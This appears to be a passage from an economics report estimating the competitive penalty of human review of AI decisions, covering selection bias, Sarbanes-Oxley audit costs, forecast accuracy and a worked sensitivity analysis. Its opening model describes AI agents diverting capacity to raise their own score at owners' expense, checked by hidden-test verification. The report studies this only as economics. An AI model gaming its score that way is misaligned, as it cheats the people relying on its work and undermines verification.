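Here m is the fraction of profit owners can expect to keep after common losses, b is the diverted capacity, ψ is the weight the agent gives to its score, and b₀ is a constant. Price changes limit diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer employees, wages fall, and useful AI work becomes more profitable at the margin, which draws agents back to it. The risk of a common loss encourages diversion, because it reduces expected profit but not the agent's score.

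Owners can lower ψ by paying for verification, such as hidden tests. In the model, each halving of ψ takes the same amount of extra verification, but the cost rises with the square of the total amount of verification. Halving ψ twice therefore costs four times as much as halving it once.

Pinter finds that owners don't always verify too little, even though each ignores the benefit to others of reducing the risk of a common loss. When all firms verify more, agents do more useful work, firms compete for employees and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable than each owner had expected, which partly undoes the reduction in diversion. Without any common risk, people would be slightly better off if all firms verified a little less. With common risk, extra verification also makes losses less likely, and this benefit may or may not outweigh the effect of higher wages.

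In the model, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification makes people better off. Suppose agents have 100 units of capacity and divert 10 of them. If firms cut capacity to 98 and spend the savings on verification, reducing diversion to 8, agents still do 90 units of useful work, but a common loss becomes less likely. Each firm starts from its most profitable mix of capacity and verification, so a small shift barely reduces its profit, though a larger one would cost more.

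The result comes from a model with one industry. In an example with two, Pinter finds that a charge on AI capacity helps in one and does harm in the other. Verification in the model also makes agents less inclined to divert capacity, whereas a review gate catches faulty outputs one at a time. Because all the firms are identical, none can lose customers to a rival that verifies less. The model is therefore more useful to a regulator deciding what to require of a whole industry than to an insurer estimating its own penalty. It suggests that a rule requiring more verification could work better if firms also installed less AI capacity.

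## Which firms report review costs, and how that biases the figures

An insurer considering a review gate can't yet time its own underwriters doing reviews, so it will look for figures from insurers that already have one. Those insurers are unlikely to be typical, so their figures may suffer from selection bias, the error that arises when the firms or decisions in a study differ systematically from those outside it. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias if it too consists of insurers with low review costs.

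A published average includes a firm's review cost only if the firm uses human review, is still doing so when asked, can separate the cost from its other spending, and is willing to share it. Each condition shifts the average, and the shifts are sometimes in opposite directions.

### Firms that find review worthwhile

Suppose review costs every insurer $12 a policy, and the savings from catching errors range evenly from $0 to $20 a policy across insurers. Only the 40% of insurers that save more than $12 keep reviewing. They save $16 on average, so their average net cost is minus $4. If every insurer reviewed, the average saving would be $10 and the average net cost $2. Data from only the insurers that review would therefore suggest that review pays for itself, although the average insurer would lose money on it.

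Published figures therefore tend to understate what review would cost a firm that doesn't have it. The bias is smaller where the law requires review, because even firms that find it expensive must keep it.

Researchers also depend on companies to give them access. He et al. call the software company they studied an "unusually favorable site" for AI, because it put no limit on employees' use of AI tools and encouraged them to experiment. They recommend reading its gains from AI as an upper bound, not an industry average. The same conditions probably put more pressure on its reviewers than reviewers at most firms would face. Selection may therefore exaggerate the cost of review in this case, because a firm whose output grows less would have shorter review queues.

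### Firms and people that drop out

Suppose review makes up 2% of total cost at five insurers and 8% at five others, for an average of 5%. If three of the insurers at 8% drop review, the average among the remaining seven falls to 3.7%. Anyone who followed the average would think review had become cheaper, although its share of cost had not changed at any of the seven.

American companies dropped out of the figures in a similar way after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts. RAND Corporation research, as reported by Fox News, found that the higher costs had prompted more small companies to go private. Private companies generally don't publish their audit fees, so later averages leave out some of the companies that found the law hardest to afford.

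Experiments can lose participants too, as happened when METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, repeated a study of programmers. In the first round, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. The second round began that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. This time, AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, although the margin of error for both groups includes no effect.

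METR believes the true gain was larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. If the developer submits only the seven, the study will find a saving of 10% instead of 25%.

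An experiment on review would have the same problem. Insurers asked to skip review for randomly chosen policies would probably hold back the policies where an error would be most expensive, so the experiment would understate the value of review. If researchers asked other insurers to add review, those with the most impatient customers would probably decline, and the experiment would understate the penalty.

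Surveys don't require anyone to change how they work, but the answers depend on who gives them. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR suspects they did so because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

### Repositories that enter the data

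An average can also change because new members join the group. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured how often people review code in 2,135 public code repositories of 224 organizations working on AI. They counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

The largest decline was among 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. Reviewers checked about 50% of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but less than 30% by the spring of 2026. Over the same period, the number of active repositories in the data more than doubled. In repositories that were active throughout, the review rate fell only to about 40%. Much of the decline may therefore come from new repositories with lower review rates, rather than from reduced review in older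 ones. The accounts also may not belong to heavy users of AI agents, since Bodkin and colleagues selected them only by the number of changes.

Bodkin and colleagues separately searched for the traces that AI coding tools leave. People reviewed changes with these traces less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. But the gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of changes.

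The review rate depends on how we weight repositories. Suppose two people at one repository make 900 changes, of which colleagues review 60%, and 18 people at another make 100 changes, of which colleagues review 80%. The review rate is 62% across all changes, but 78% if we weight each repository by its number of contributors. The 62% is the better estimate of how much code someone has checked, and the 78% is closer to the practice of a typical contributor's team.

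The choice of organizations and the detection method add further biases. Bodkin and colleagues excluded organizations with almost no visible AI use. Some of the changes without traces of AI were probably AI-written too, which would make any real gap look smaller. The review rate is also a poor measure of how thorough the reviews are. For changes without traces of AI, the rate stayed near 80%, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half.

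### Costs without a budget line

An insurer can find the cost of review in its budget if it has a department of reviewing underwriters, but not if its underwriters check AI drafts between phone calls. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, likewise finds that the cost of complying with that law is hard to separate from companies' broader costs.

Firms with a separate budget for review are usually large, so they spend more dollars on it than the average firm but often a smaller share of their total cost. Audit fees show how much that share can vary with size. According to an earlier GAO report that Fox News describes, public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. A small company that used the large companies' figure would underestimate its own audit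 fees almost ninefold.

The bias in the cost share can also go the other way if a firm set up a separate review budget because it does an unusually large amount of review.

### Firms with a stake in the answer

A company that opposes a rule has a reason to overstate its cost. Before the United States introduced tradable permits for power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions, industry estimates of the cost reached $1,500 a ton. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reports that the permits later traded at about $150. Industry may have exaggerated, but the equipment that removes sulfur from smoke also worked better than engineers had expected.

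In other situations, a firm gains by understating the cost. Suppose a regulator plans to charge insurers for every policy they don't review, with the charge set just high enough to make review worthwhile. Insurers would want the regulator to think review is cheap, so that the charge would be lower. If the regulator instead planned to issue a limited number of permits for unreviewed policies, insurers would want review to look expensive, so that they would get more permits. Harrington and colleagues cite a model by Kwerel with the same result for pollution.

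Some firms may want a rule because it hurts their rivals more than it hurts them. Du Pont owned patents on substitutes for CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and may have seen the end of CFCs as a chance to gain market share. An insurer that already reviews every policy could gain from telling legislators that compulsory review would be cheap. Companies that sell software to replace human reviewers have an interest in saying it would be expensive.

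PwC's *Human oversight* (2026), a sponsored survey, found that 93% of decision-makers consider AI oversight important or critical, but only 7% have it consistently embedded across their organization. The trade publication CIO.com conducted the research with PwC UK, a consulting and accounting firm. PwC sells advice on problems like this, so it benefits from a large gap between the two figures.

The article doesn't state how many people answered or how CIO.com chose them, so the sample is hard to judge. Much of the article concerns the views of IT leaders, who may not know how much time an underwriter spends on review. More respondents were likely to call oversight important than to report embedding it consistently, whatever their firms were doing, because embedding it across a large organization is difficult and anyone can call it important without committing to anything.

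In the same survey, 53% of leaders named accuracy as the outcome that human involvement had improved most, but that doesn't show how much accuracy improved. The article also claims that reviewing routine, low-risk decisions adds cost but not value, without giving a figure for either. The survey may help a firm see which problems others report, but it provides no input for estimating the competitive penalty.

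### Why cost forecasts miss in both directions

One way to judge how far to trust such figures is to compare forecasts with what firms later paid. The published version of Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's study (2000) does this for 28 rules, most of them on pollution or workplace safety. Simpson's *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) summarizes similar comparisons, including one by the White House budget office and one by Hodges of industry forecasts.

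| Forecasts | Number compared | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' forecasts, Harrington and colleagues | 28 | 14 | 3 |
| Regulators' forecasts, White House budget office | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| Industry's forecasts, Hodges | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The remaining forecasts were roughly accurate or impossible to classify. Eleven of the 12 industry forecasts were more than double the actual cost, which suggests that firms' interests affected the forecasts. The two sets of regulators' forecasts overlap because the budget office took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues.

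Regulators often overestimated the total cost of a rule even when they were right about the cost per unit. At US environmental and workplace safety agencies, forecasts of unit cost were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were lower than forecast mainly because the rules had less effect than officials expected, in some cases because firms didn't comply. If half of insurers ignored a rule that required review, the total cost would be half the forecast even if each review cost as much as predicted, and reviewers would catch only about half as many errors.

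New technology was another common reason for lower costs. Power plants, for instance, found that low-sulfur coal could make up 40% of the mixture in some older boilers, rather than the 5% analysts had assumed. Some forecasts were also too high because officials calculated a maximum instead of a best estimate, or relaxed the rule after making the forecast.

Forecasts that were too low often left something out. Harrington and colleagues cite a case in which environmental officials omitted batteries and fluorescent lamps from their forecasts for several waste rules because they weren't sure the rules would cover them. The rules did cover them, and a later exemption saved an estimated $200 million.

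A forecast can also be too low because a firm that picks the cheapest-looking option tends to pick one it has underestimated, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Suppose an insurer considers three designs for its review gate. Each would cost $12 a policy, but the insurer estimates $9, $12 and $15. It chooses the $9 design and spends a third more than planned, although its estimates were right on average.

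Simpson points out that counting how many forecasts were too high is a poor test of bias. Suppose a rule costs three insurers $50,000 each and a fourth $250,000. The average is $100,000, so a forecast of that amount for each insurer is too high in three cases out of four but exactly right in total. The average ratio of forecast to actual cost is 1.6, which also wrongly suggests a bias. Simpson used a regression that avoids both problems and found no clear evidence that regulators' forecasts were biased, but the test covered only 18 forecasts and could easily have missed a bias. Simpson mainly concludes that the forecasts are inaccurate.

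The rules whose costs researchers check are also an unrepresentative sample. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 version of Harrington and colleagues' study used market incentives such as tradable permits, although few rules do. Regulators had overestimated the cost of seven of these eight. Harrington and colleagues suggest that market-incentive rules are easier to study and more interesting to economists. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) notes that studies of actual costs remain rare.

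### A compulsory check on company accounts

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act resembles a rule that requires human review. Part (a) requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Part (b) requires an outside auditor to check those controls.

The US stock market regulator, the SEC (2003), forecast that preparing the managers' report would cost an average of $91,000 per company, including $35,286 for outside professionals. A study that counted only their fees would therefore have missed 61% of the forecast cost. As the bills arrived, many companies ridiculed the forecast as far too low, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The SEC's acting chief accountant at the time later admitted in Compliance Week that the regulator hadn't understood how much time and effort the work would take.

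*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used a size threshold to measure the rule's actual effect. Companies could delay compliance if their public float, the value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. A company with a float of $76 million should be much like one with $74 million, so a sudden difference in costs at the threshold is probably due to the rule. Iliev found that section 404 made companies report their earnings more cautiously but imposed real costs, and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. Market value reflects expected profit, so this result is closer to a profit penalty than audit fees would be.

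The comparison fails if companies choose which side of the threshold they fall on. A company could keep its float below $75 million by having insiders buy shares or by releasing bad news. If the companies with the highest compliance costs did so, those left above the threshold would have lower costs, and the comparison would understate the average cost. Iliev therefore predicted each company's side in 2004 from its float in 2002, before the threshold for section 404 existed.

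*Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* (Dharmapala 2016) instead used this avoidance to measure the cost. From 2003 to 2015, companies filed 257 more annual reports with floats between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,334 the overall pattern predicted. Before the law, there was no such excess. Dharmapala estimates that companies near the threshold reduced their float by an average of $1.7 million. Given what such a reduction costs, this implies that they valued avoiding the auditor's check at $4 million to $6 million, net of any benefits from the check. The figure covers all the years they expected to stay exempt.

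An interested party's estimate can still be roughly right. Ann Wagner, a congresswoman critical of the rule, estimated that the auditor's check often costs over $1 million a year, according to the accounting firm Rehmann. Dharmapala's estimate would be similar, at $1 million to $1.5 million a year, if companies expected to stay exempt for four years.

Regulators had expected the cost to fall as companies gained experience. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, tested this with companies whose floats were between $25 million and $125 million. From 2004 to 2015, the auditor's check raised audit fees by an estimated 50% and administrative and sales expenses by 25%. These extra costs shrank in 2009 and 2010 but returned in 2011, after regulators began looking more closely in 2010 at how auditors test internal controls. The costs had probably fallen because companies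 and auditors did less work, not because they became more efficient. If a firm's review cost falls, it is likewise unclear whether its reviewers did less work or became more efficient unless the firm also measures its catch rate.

McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that the auditor's check made financial statements more reliable. However, the accounting firm Schneider Downs notes that the check's costs are easier to quantify than benefits such as avoided losses. Accounting firms earn money from these checks, but the point also applies to human review.

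Section 404 may be a better guide to compulsory review than the pollution rules. A power plant that has to limit emissions can look for the cheapest method, while section 404 prescribes the procedure itself and leaves less room to save money. A rule that a person must approve every decision would also prescribe a procedure, so a forecast that counted only the minutes of review would probably be too low.

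### Bounds for the firms that don't report

When only some firms report, the simplest remedy is to calculate how high or low the true average could be. The average for all firms is:

mean of all firms = r × mean of reporting firms + (1 − r) × mean of the others

Suppose 30% of firms report their cost share, and the mean of those reports is 8%. If every other firm's cost share is between 0 and 20%, the mean across all firms is between 2.4% (0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 0%) and 16.4% (0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 20%).

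Surveying more firms doesn't narrow this range if 70% still don't answer. If 80% answered and their mean was the same, the range would narrow to 6.4% to 10.4%.

The calculation requires a credible maximum, but no assumption about why some firms don't report their costs. A maximum of 20% would be too low for the translation agency in the earlier example, where review was 77% of total cost. Using 77% instead raises the upper bound to about 56%.

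Assuming a direction for the bias can narrow the range. If the mean review cost at firms that don't report is at least as high as at firms that do, the true mean lies between 8% and 16.4%. That assumption is reasonable if most of the non-reporting firms dropped review because it was expensive, but not if they never separated a small review cost from their other spending.

Real data can also give very wide bounds. In METR's first study, developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long the same task would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

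### Heckman's correction

A method developed by the economist James Heckman gives a single estimate instead of a range, but it needs stronger assumptions. It works best with a variable that affects whether a firm reports its review costs but not how high those costs are.

Suppose a trade association surveys insurers about their review costs and sends a reminder to a randomly chosen half. Of the insurers that get the reminder, 40% answer, with a mean cost share of 8.3%. Of the rest, 20% answer, with a mean of 7.4%. Overall, 30% answer, with a mean of 8%, as in the previous example. The reminder doesn't change anyone's costs, so the insurers that answer only because of it must have higher costs, on average, than those that would answer anyway. The insurers that don't answer even with a reminder probably have higher costs still.

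Heckman's correction extends this pattern to them. In its simplest form, the formula is:

mean of reporting firms = true mean + c × λ

λ measures how much more willing to report the reporting firms are than the average firm. If willingness follows a bell curve, λ is 1.40 when 20% of firms report, 0.97 when 40% do, and zero when all do. The number c shows how the cost share changes with willingness. The two groups give two equations:

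7.4 = true mean + 1.40 × c

8.3 = true mean + 0.97 × c

Solving them gives a c of about −2.1 and a true mean of 10.3%, compared with the 8% that insurers reported.

The result depends on assuming a bell curve. If the mean cost share instead rose linearly with the fraction of firms that report, the true mean would be 11%. The correction also magnifies chance differences between the two groups, so it needs a large sample. Without something like the reminder, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed curve, so the bounds are more trustworthy.

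### Rules that take the choice away

A rule that forces some firms to review provides better evidence, because those firms don't choose whether to review. Researchers can compare firms just above and below a size threshold like the one in section 404, as long as firms can't easily control which side they fall on and no other rule starts at the same size. The result applies only to firms near that size.

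Comparing competitors can also exaggerate the penalty. Suppose two insurers have 1,000 customers each, and a new rule requires only one of them to use human review. If ten customers leave that insurer for its competitor because of the review, it has 990 customers and the competitor has 1,010. The gap is 20 customers, but the insurer that had to review lost only ten.

Researchers can also use a rule that takes effect at different times in different places. If one state requires insurers to review every policy a year before a second state does, researchers can compare the changes in cost using the difference-in-differences method that He and colleagues used for developers. This assumes that costs would otherwise have risen equally in both states, and that insurers in the second state didn't start reviewing early. The method measures a cost that all insurers in a state bear, so the change in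 their sales would not show what a single insurer loses by reviewing alone.

Compulsory disclosure means firms can't choose whether to report, though they can still choose whether to review. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a reason whenever they remove or restrict a user's content, and to state whether they used automation to find the content or make the decision. All platforms except small ones must also send these statements to a public database. Researchers can therefore use the database, rather than voluntary reports, to compare how often platforms automate decisions.

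The database doesn't record how long reviewers spend on decisions or what they earn, so it can help estimate the fraction of decisions that people review but not the cost. It also leaves out decisions to keep content online. Platforms classify their own decisions, so one might call a decision partly automated if an employee clicked "approve" after two seconds, while another might do so only if the employee had read the post. A disclosure rule for review costs would need to define what counts as a review and require every firm to report its reviewers' paid hours, its total number of decisions and the results of an independent recheck.

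## A complete estimate worked through with ranges

In this invented example, a firm settles claims for insurers, which pay it a fee for each case. An AI system decides the claims, and employees review some of its decisions before they take effect. The firm's rival is identical but has no review. The rival charges $100 a case and has a unit cost of $80, including losses from errors, so the firm would have the same price and cost without review.

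### The central estimate

Employees review 30% of cases. A review takes 12 minutes, an employee's hour costs $60, and utilization is 75%. Of the decisions they review, 4% are faulty, and they catch 60% of these. An error they miss costs the firm $400, and one they catch costs $20 to repair. Reviewers also wrongly send back 2% of the sound decisions they see, which costs $25 each time. The firm's pass-through is 0.6 and its price elasticity is −5. Review delays a case by six hours, and insurers value each hour at $0.20.

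| Step, per average case | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review cost | 0.3 × (12 ÷ 60) × $60 ÷ 0.75 | $4.800 |
| Wrongly returned decisions | 0.3 × 0.96 × 0.02 × $25 | $0.144 |
| Savings from caught errors | 0.3 × 0.04 × 0.6 × ($400 − $20) | $2.736 |
| Net review cost | $4.800 + $0.144 − $2.736 | $2.208 |
| Net review cost as a share of unit cost | $2.208 ÷ $80 | 2.76% |
| Price increase | 0.6 × 2.76% | 1.66% |
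| Sales lost through price | 5 × 1.66% | 8.3% |
| Value of the delay | 0.3 × 6 × $0.20 | $0.36 |
| Sales lost through delay | 5 × $0.36 ÷ $100 | 1.8% |
| Sales penalty | 8.3% + 1.8% | 10.1% |

With review, the firm handles 899 cases for every 1,000 it would handle without it. It charges $101.66 and has a unit cost of $82.21, so its margin is $19.45 instead of $20. Its profit falls from $20,000 to about $17,490, a penalty of 12.6%.

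Leaving out the errors would almost double the sales penalty. With $4.80 in place of $2.21, the same formula gives 19.8%.

The calculation also averages the six-hour delay over all cases to get 1.8 hours per case. This is reasonable here because each insurer sends the firm thousands of cases, but it would be less so if each customer sent only one.

### Where the penalty disappears

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, requires officials to calculate at least some switching values, which are the input values at which the conclusion changes. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) finds one by setting a project's net benefit to zero and solving for the unknown input. The example project costs £2 million at the start and would stop being worthwhile if that cost reached about £2.58 million.

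The same method shows how expensive errors must be for review to cost the firm no sales. Review has to lower the firm's price by $0.36 to make up for the delay. With a pass-through of 0.6, that requires a net review cost of −$0.48, so caught errors must save $5.424 per average case:

0.3 × 0.04 × 0.6 × (L − $20) = $5.424

L, the firm's loss from an escaped error, is then about $773. Review pays for itself in direct costs once L reaches about $707. Between $707 and $773, review makes cases cheaper to handle, but the firm still loses sales because of the delay. The profit penalty disappears at about $757.

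The sales penalty would also disappear if 7.9% of the reviewed decisions were faulty, or if a review took 5.3 minutes and caught just as many errors. A higher catch rate alone would not eliminate the penalty, which would still be 3.2% if reviewers caught every error.

A single figure for L is accurate only if each error costs about the same, which is not always true. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* describes a US law under which states must pay at least 5% of food benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or higher. Correcting a few more errors could save a state just above the threshold hundreds of millions of dollars, but it would not change the charge for a state already below it. If an insurer could cancel its contract with the claims firm above some error rate, the firm's L would jump in the same way.

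### One input at a time

The next table changes one input and keeps the others at their central values. The ranges are judgments, though other studies support some of them. The food assistance simulation assumes that a reviewer costs $40 an hour including benefits, and that an ordinary check corrects errors half the time. It cites a state whose experienced caseworkers needed about 7.5 minutes to check several parts of a case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems of nearly equal accuracy that needed human review rates of 29.6% and 39.2% to reach the same reliability.

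| Input | Central value | Range | Sales penalty | Profit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per escaped error | $400 | $800 to $200 | −0.7% to 15.5% | −1.6% to 19.3% |
| Price elasticity | −5 | −2 to −8 | 4.0% to 16.1% | 6.7% to 18.4% |
| Minutes per review | 12 | 8 to 16 | 4.1% to 16.1% | 4.8% to 20.1% |
| Faulty decisions among those reviewed | 4% | 6% to 2% | 4.9% to 15.2% | 5.9% to 19.0% |
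| Cost of a reviewer's hour | $60 | $40 to $70 | 4.1% to 13.1% | 4.8% to 16.3% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 80% to 30% | 6.7% to 15.2% | 8.2% to 19.0% |
| Pass-through | 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 7.3% to 15.6% | 12.4% to 13.3% |
| Utilization | 75% | 90% to 60% | 7.1% to 14.6% | 8.7% to 18.2% |
| Delay of a reviewed case | 6 hours | 1 to 24 hours | 8.6% to 15.5% | 11.1% to 17.8% |
| Share of cases reviewed | 30% | 20% to 40% | 6.7% to 13.4% | 8.4% to 16.6% |
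| Value of an hour | $0.20 | $0.05 to $0.50 | 8.7% to 12.8% | 11.2% to 15.2% |
| Sound decisions wrongly returned | 2% | 1% to 10% | 9.8% to 12.2% | 12.2% to 15.3% |

The rival's unit cost stays at $80 in every row. That $80 includes the rival's losses from errors, so doubling the loss per error would raise it by at least $4.80. Holding it at $80 assumes the rival's other costs are lower by the same amount, so that each row changes only the effect of review.

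The order of the rows depends on the ranges. If the firm timed its reviewers and found they took 11 to 13 minutes, the review-time row would drop to near the bottom. As in the insurer's case, pass-through affects sales a lot but hardly affects profit.

Varying one input at a time can show that a conclusion holds even when the numbers behind it change. In the food assistance simulation, AI flags alone brought between 14 and 27 states below the threshold, depending on which errors the AI could detect. But in every test, combining AI flags with risk scores was cheaper than using risk scores alone in most of the states where both methods worked.

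The table can't show what happens when two inputs are wrong at once. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 papers on valuing investments and found that most changed only one input at a time. They point out that this misses joint effects even in a formula as simple as price times quantity.

For the claims firm, an $800 loss per error lowers the sales penalty by 10.8 percentage points, and an elasticity of −8 raises it by 6 points. Adding both changes to the central estimate gives a penalty of 5.3%, but changing both inputs together in the formula gives a sales gain of 1.2%. At an $800 loss per error, review makes the firm's service slightly more attractive, and the resulting sales gain is larger when customers respond more strongly to price.

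### All the uncertain inputs together

Setting all twelve inputs to their worst values is not a useful way to combine them. It gives a sales penalty of 168%, which is impossible. If each worst value had a one-in-four chance and the inputs were independent, all twelve would occur together in about one case in 17 million.

A better method gives each value a probability. For each of the four inputs at the top of the table, the central value gets a 50% chance and the two ends get 25% each. If these inputs are independent and the remaining inputs stay at their central values, there are 81 combinations, few enough to calculate them all.

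| Sales penalty | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below zero (review raises sales) | 19% |
| 0 to 5% | 18% |
| 5% to 15% | 32% |
| 15% to 20% | 18% |
| Above 20% | 13% |

The central estimate of 10.1% is in the middle group, but there is about a two-thirds chance that the true penalty is outside that group. There is about an 80% chance that the true effect is between a 2% gain in sales and a 21% loss. The highest combination gives a 38% loss, but this figure is only a rough guide because the formula works for small changes.

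The average penalty is 8.7%, lower than the central estimate. The *Green Book* defines a central estimate as the most likely value, which need not be the average. Here the two differ because the possible losses per error are skewed, with an average of $450 rather than $400.

Even when multiplying central values gives the right average, it hides the spread. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how misleading this can be. In one example, the chance of intelligent life arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using 0.1 for every factor gives one chance in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 with intelligent life, and an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, because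 a few very high products raised the average while many others were far below it.

The claims firm's estimate has fewer uncertain factors and narrower ranges, so its central figure is less misleading. But a manager who saw only "10.1%" would not know that review had almost a one-in-five chance of raising sales.

Three values for each of the twelve inputs would give 531,441 combinations. Analysts usually draw several thousand at random instead, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Kozlova and Yeomans recommend also calculating how much of the spread comes from each input. The loss per error alone accounts for 34% of the variance in the 81 combinations, minutes per review for 18%, the error rate for 17% and elasticity for 14%. The remaining 17% comes from inputs acting together. The firm would learn most from a better estimate of what errors cost it, although timing its reviewers would probably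 be cheaper.

### When inputs move together

Using all 81 combinations assumes that the inputs are independent. Iskandar (2026) warns in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* that this assumption can give weight to implausible combinations and distort the range, for example by making it too narrow. In Iskandar's example, which resembles a review gate, inspectors must decide how many animals in an imported herd to test, when tests cost money and a missed infection could start an outbreak. The results changed noticeably with the assumed links between inputs, such as the link between the test's ability to detect sick animals and its ability to clear healthy ones.

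If nobody knows how two inputs are linked, the analyst can keep the probabilities for each and try every possible link. Suppose the claims firm doesn't know whether a high error rate goes with expensive errors or cheap ones. If the highest error rate always comes with the highest loss per error, and the lowest with the lowest, the average sales penalty is 6.7%. If the highest error rate always comes with the lowest loss per error, and the lowest rate with the highest loss, it is 10.8%. Any other link gives an average between these two.

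Sometimes the firm knows enough about a link between two inputs to include it. A shorter review catches fewer errors, so review time and the catch rate should change together. If Lijo's detection curve is set so that a 12-minute review catches 60% of errors, an 8-minute review catches 46% and a 16-minute review catches 71%. The sales penalty then ranges from 6.5% to 14.3% instead of from 4.1% to 16.1%, so ignoring the link here overstates the uncertainty.

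A link between inputs can even reverse the direction of an effect. In the table, returning 10% of sound decisions instead of 2% raises the penalty to 12.2%. But reviewers who return more sound decisions usually also catch more faulty ones. In the model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), reviewers who catch 60% of errors while returning 2% of sound decisions would catch about 85% if they returned 10%. The firm's sales penalty would then fall to 8.0%, because the extra caught errors save more than the extra returns cost.

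Utilization and delay should change together too, as in the earlier queueing table.

### What to report

Health economists have a standard for reporting estimates like this one. Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024), in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence*, list 38 items to report, including every input with its range and source, the version of the AI, and whether its users can overrule it. They tried the list on nine published evaluations and found five items that none of the nine reported adequately.

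According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), every company pilot of an AI system reports accuracy, but almost none reports whether the AI signals its own likely errors or gives citations that reviewers can trace. A review estimate needs this information most because these two features determine how much work the checking takes.

To let others redo an estimate of the competitive penalty, a firm or researcher should report:

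- **The comparison:** the product, its price and its unit cost without review, whether that cost includes losses from errors, and what rivals are assumed to do.
- **The review:** what reviewers can change, which cases they see and why, the minutes per review and how the firm measured them, the hourly cost, and utilization.
- **The errors:** the error rate in reviewed and unreviewed cases separately, the catch rate and the rate of wrong returns from the same audit, and the part of each loss that the firm itself bears. As Lijo recommends, the auditors should not know which cases had been reviewed.
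- **The delay:** how much later customers get the product, including the slowest tenth of cases, in the same period as the other figures.
- **The market:** pass-through and whether it is in percent or in money, the price elasticity, the value of time, and the industry and year each figure comes from.
- **The uncertainty:** a range for every input, how likely the true value is to fall inside it, and which inputs the estimate treats as linked.
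- **The result:** sales and profit penalties separately, each with its range, the main switching values, and the spreadsheet or code.
- **The source:** who paid for the estimate, and how many of the firms asked for data refused or had already dropped review.
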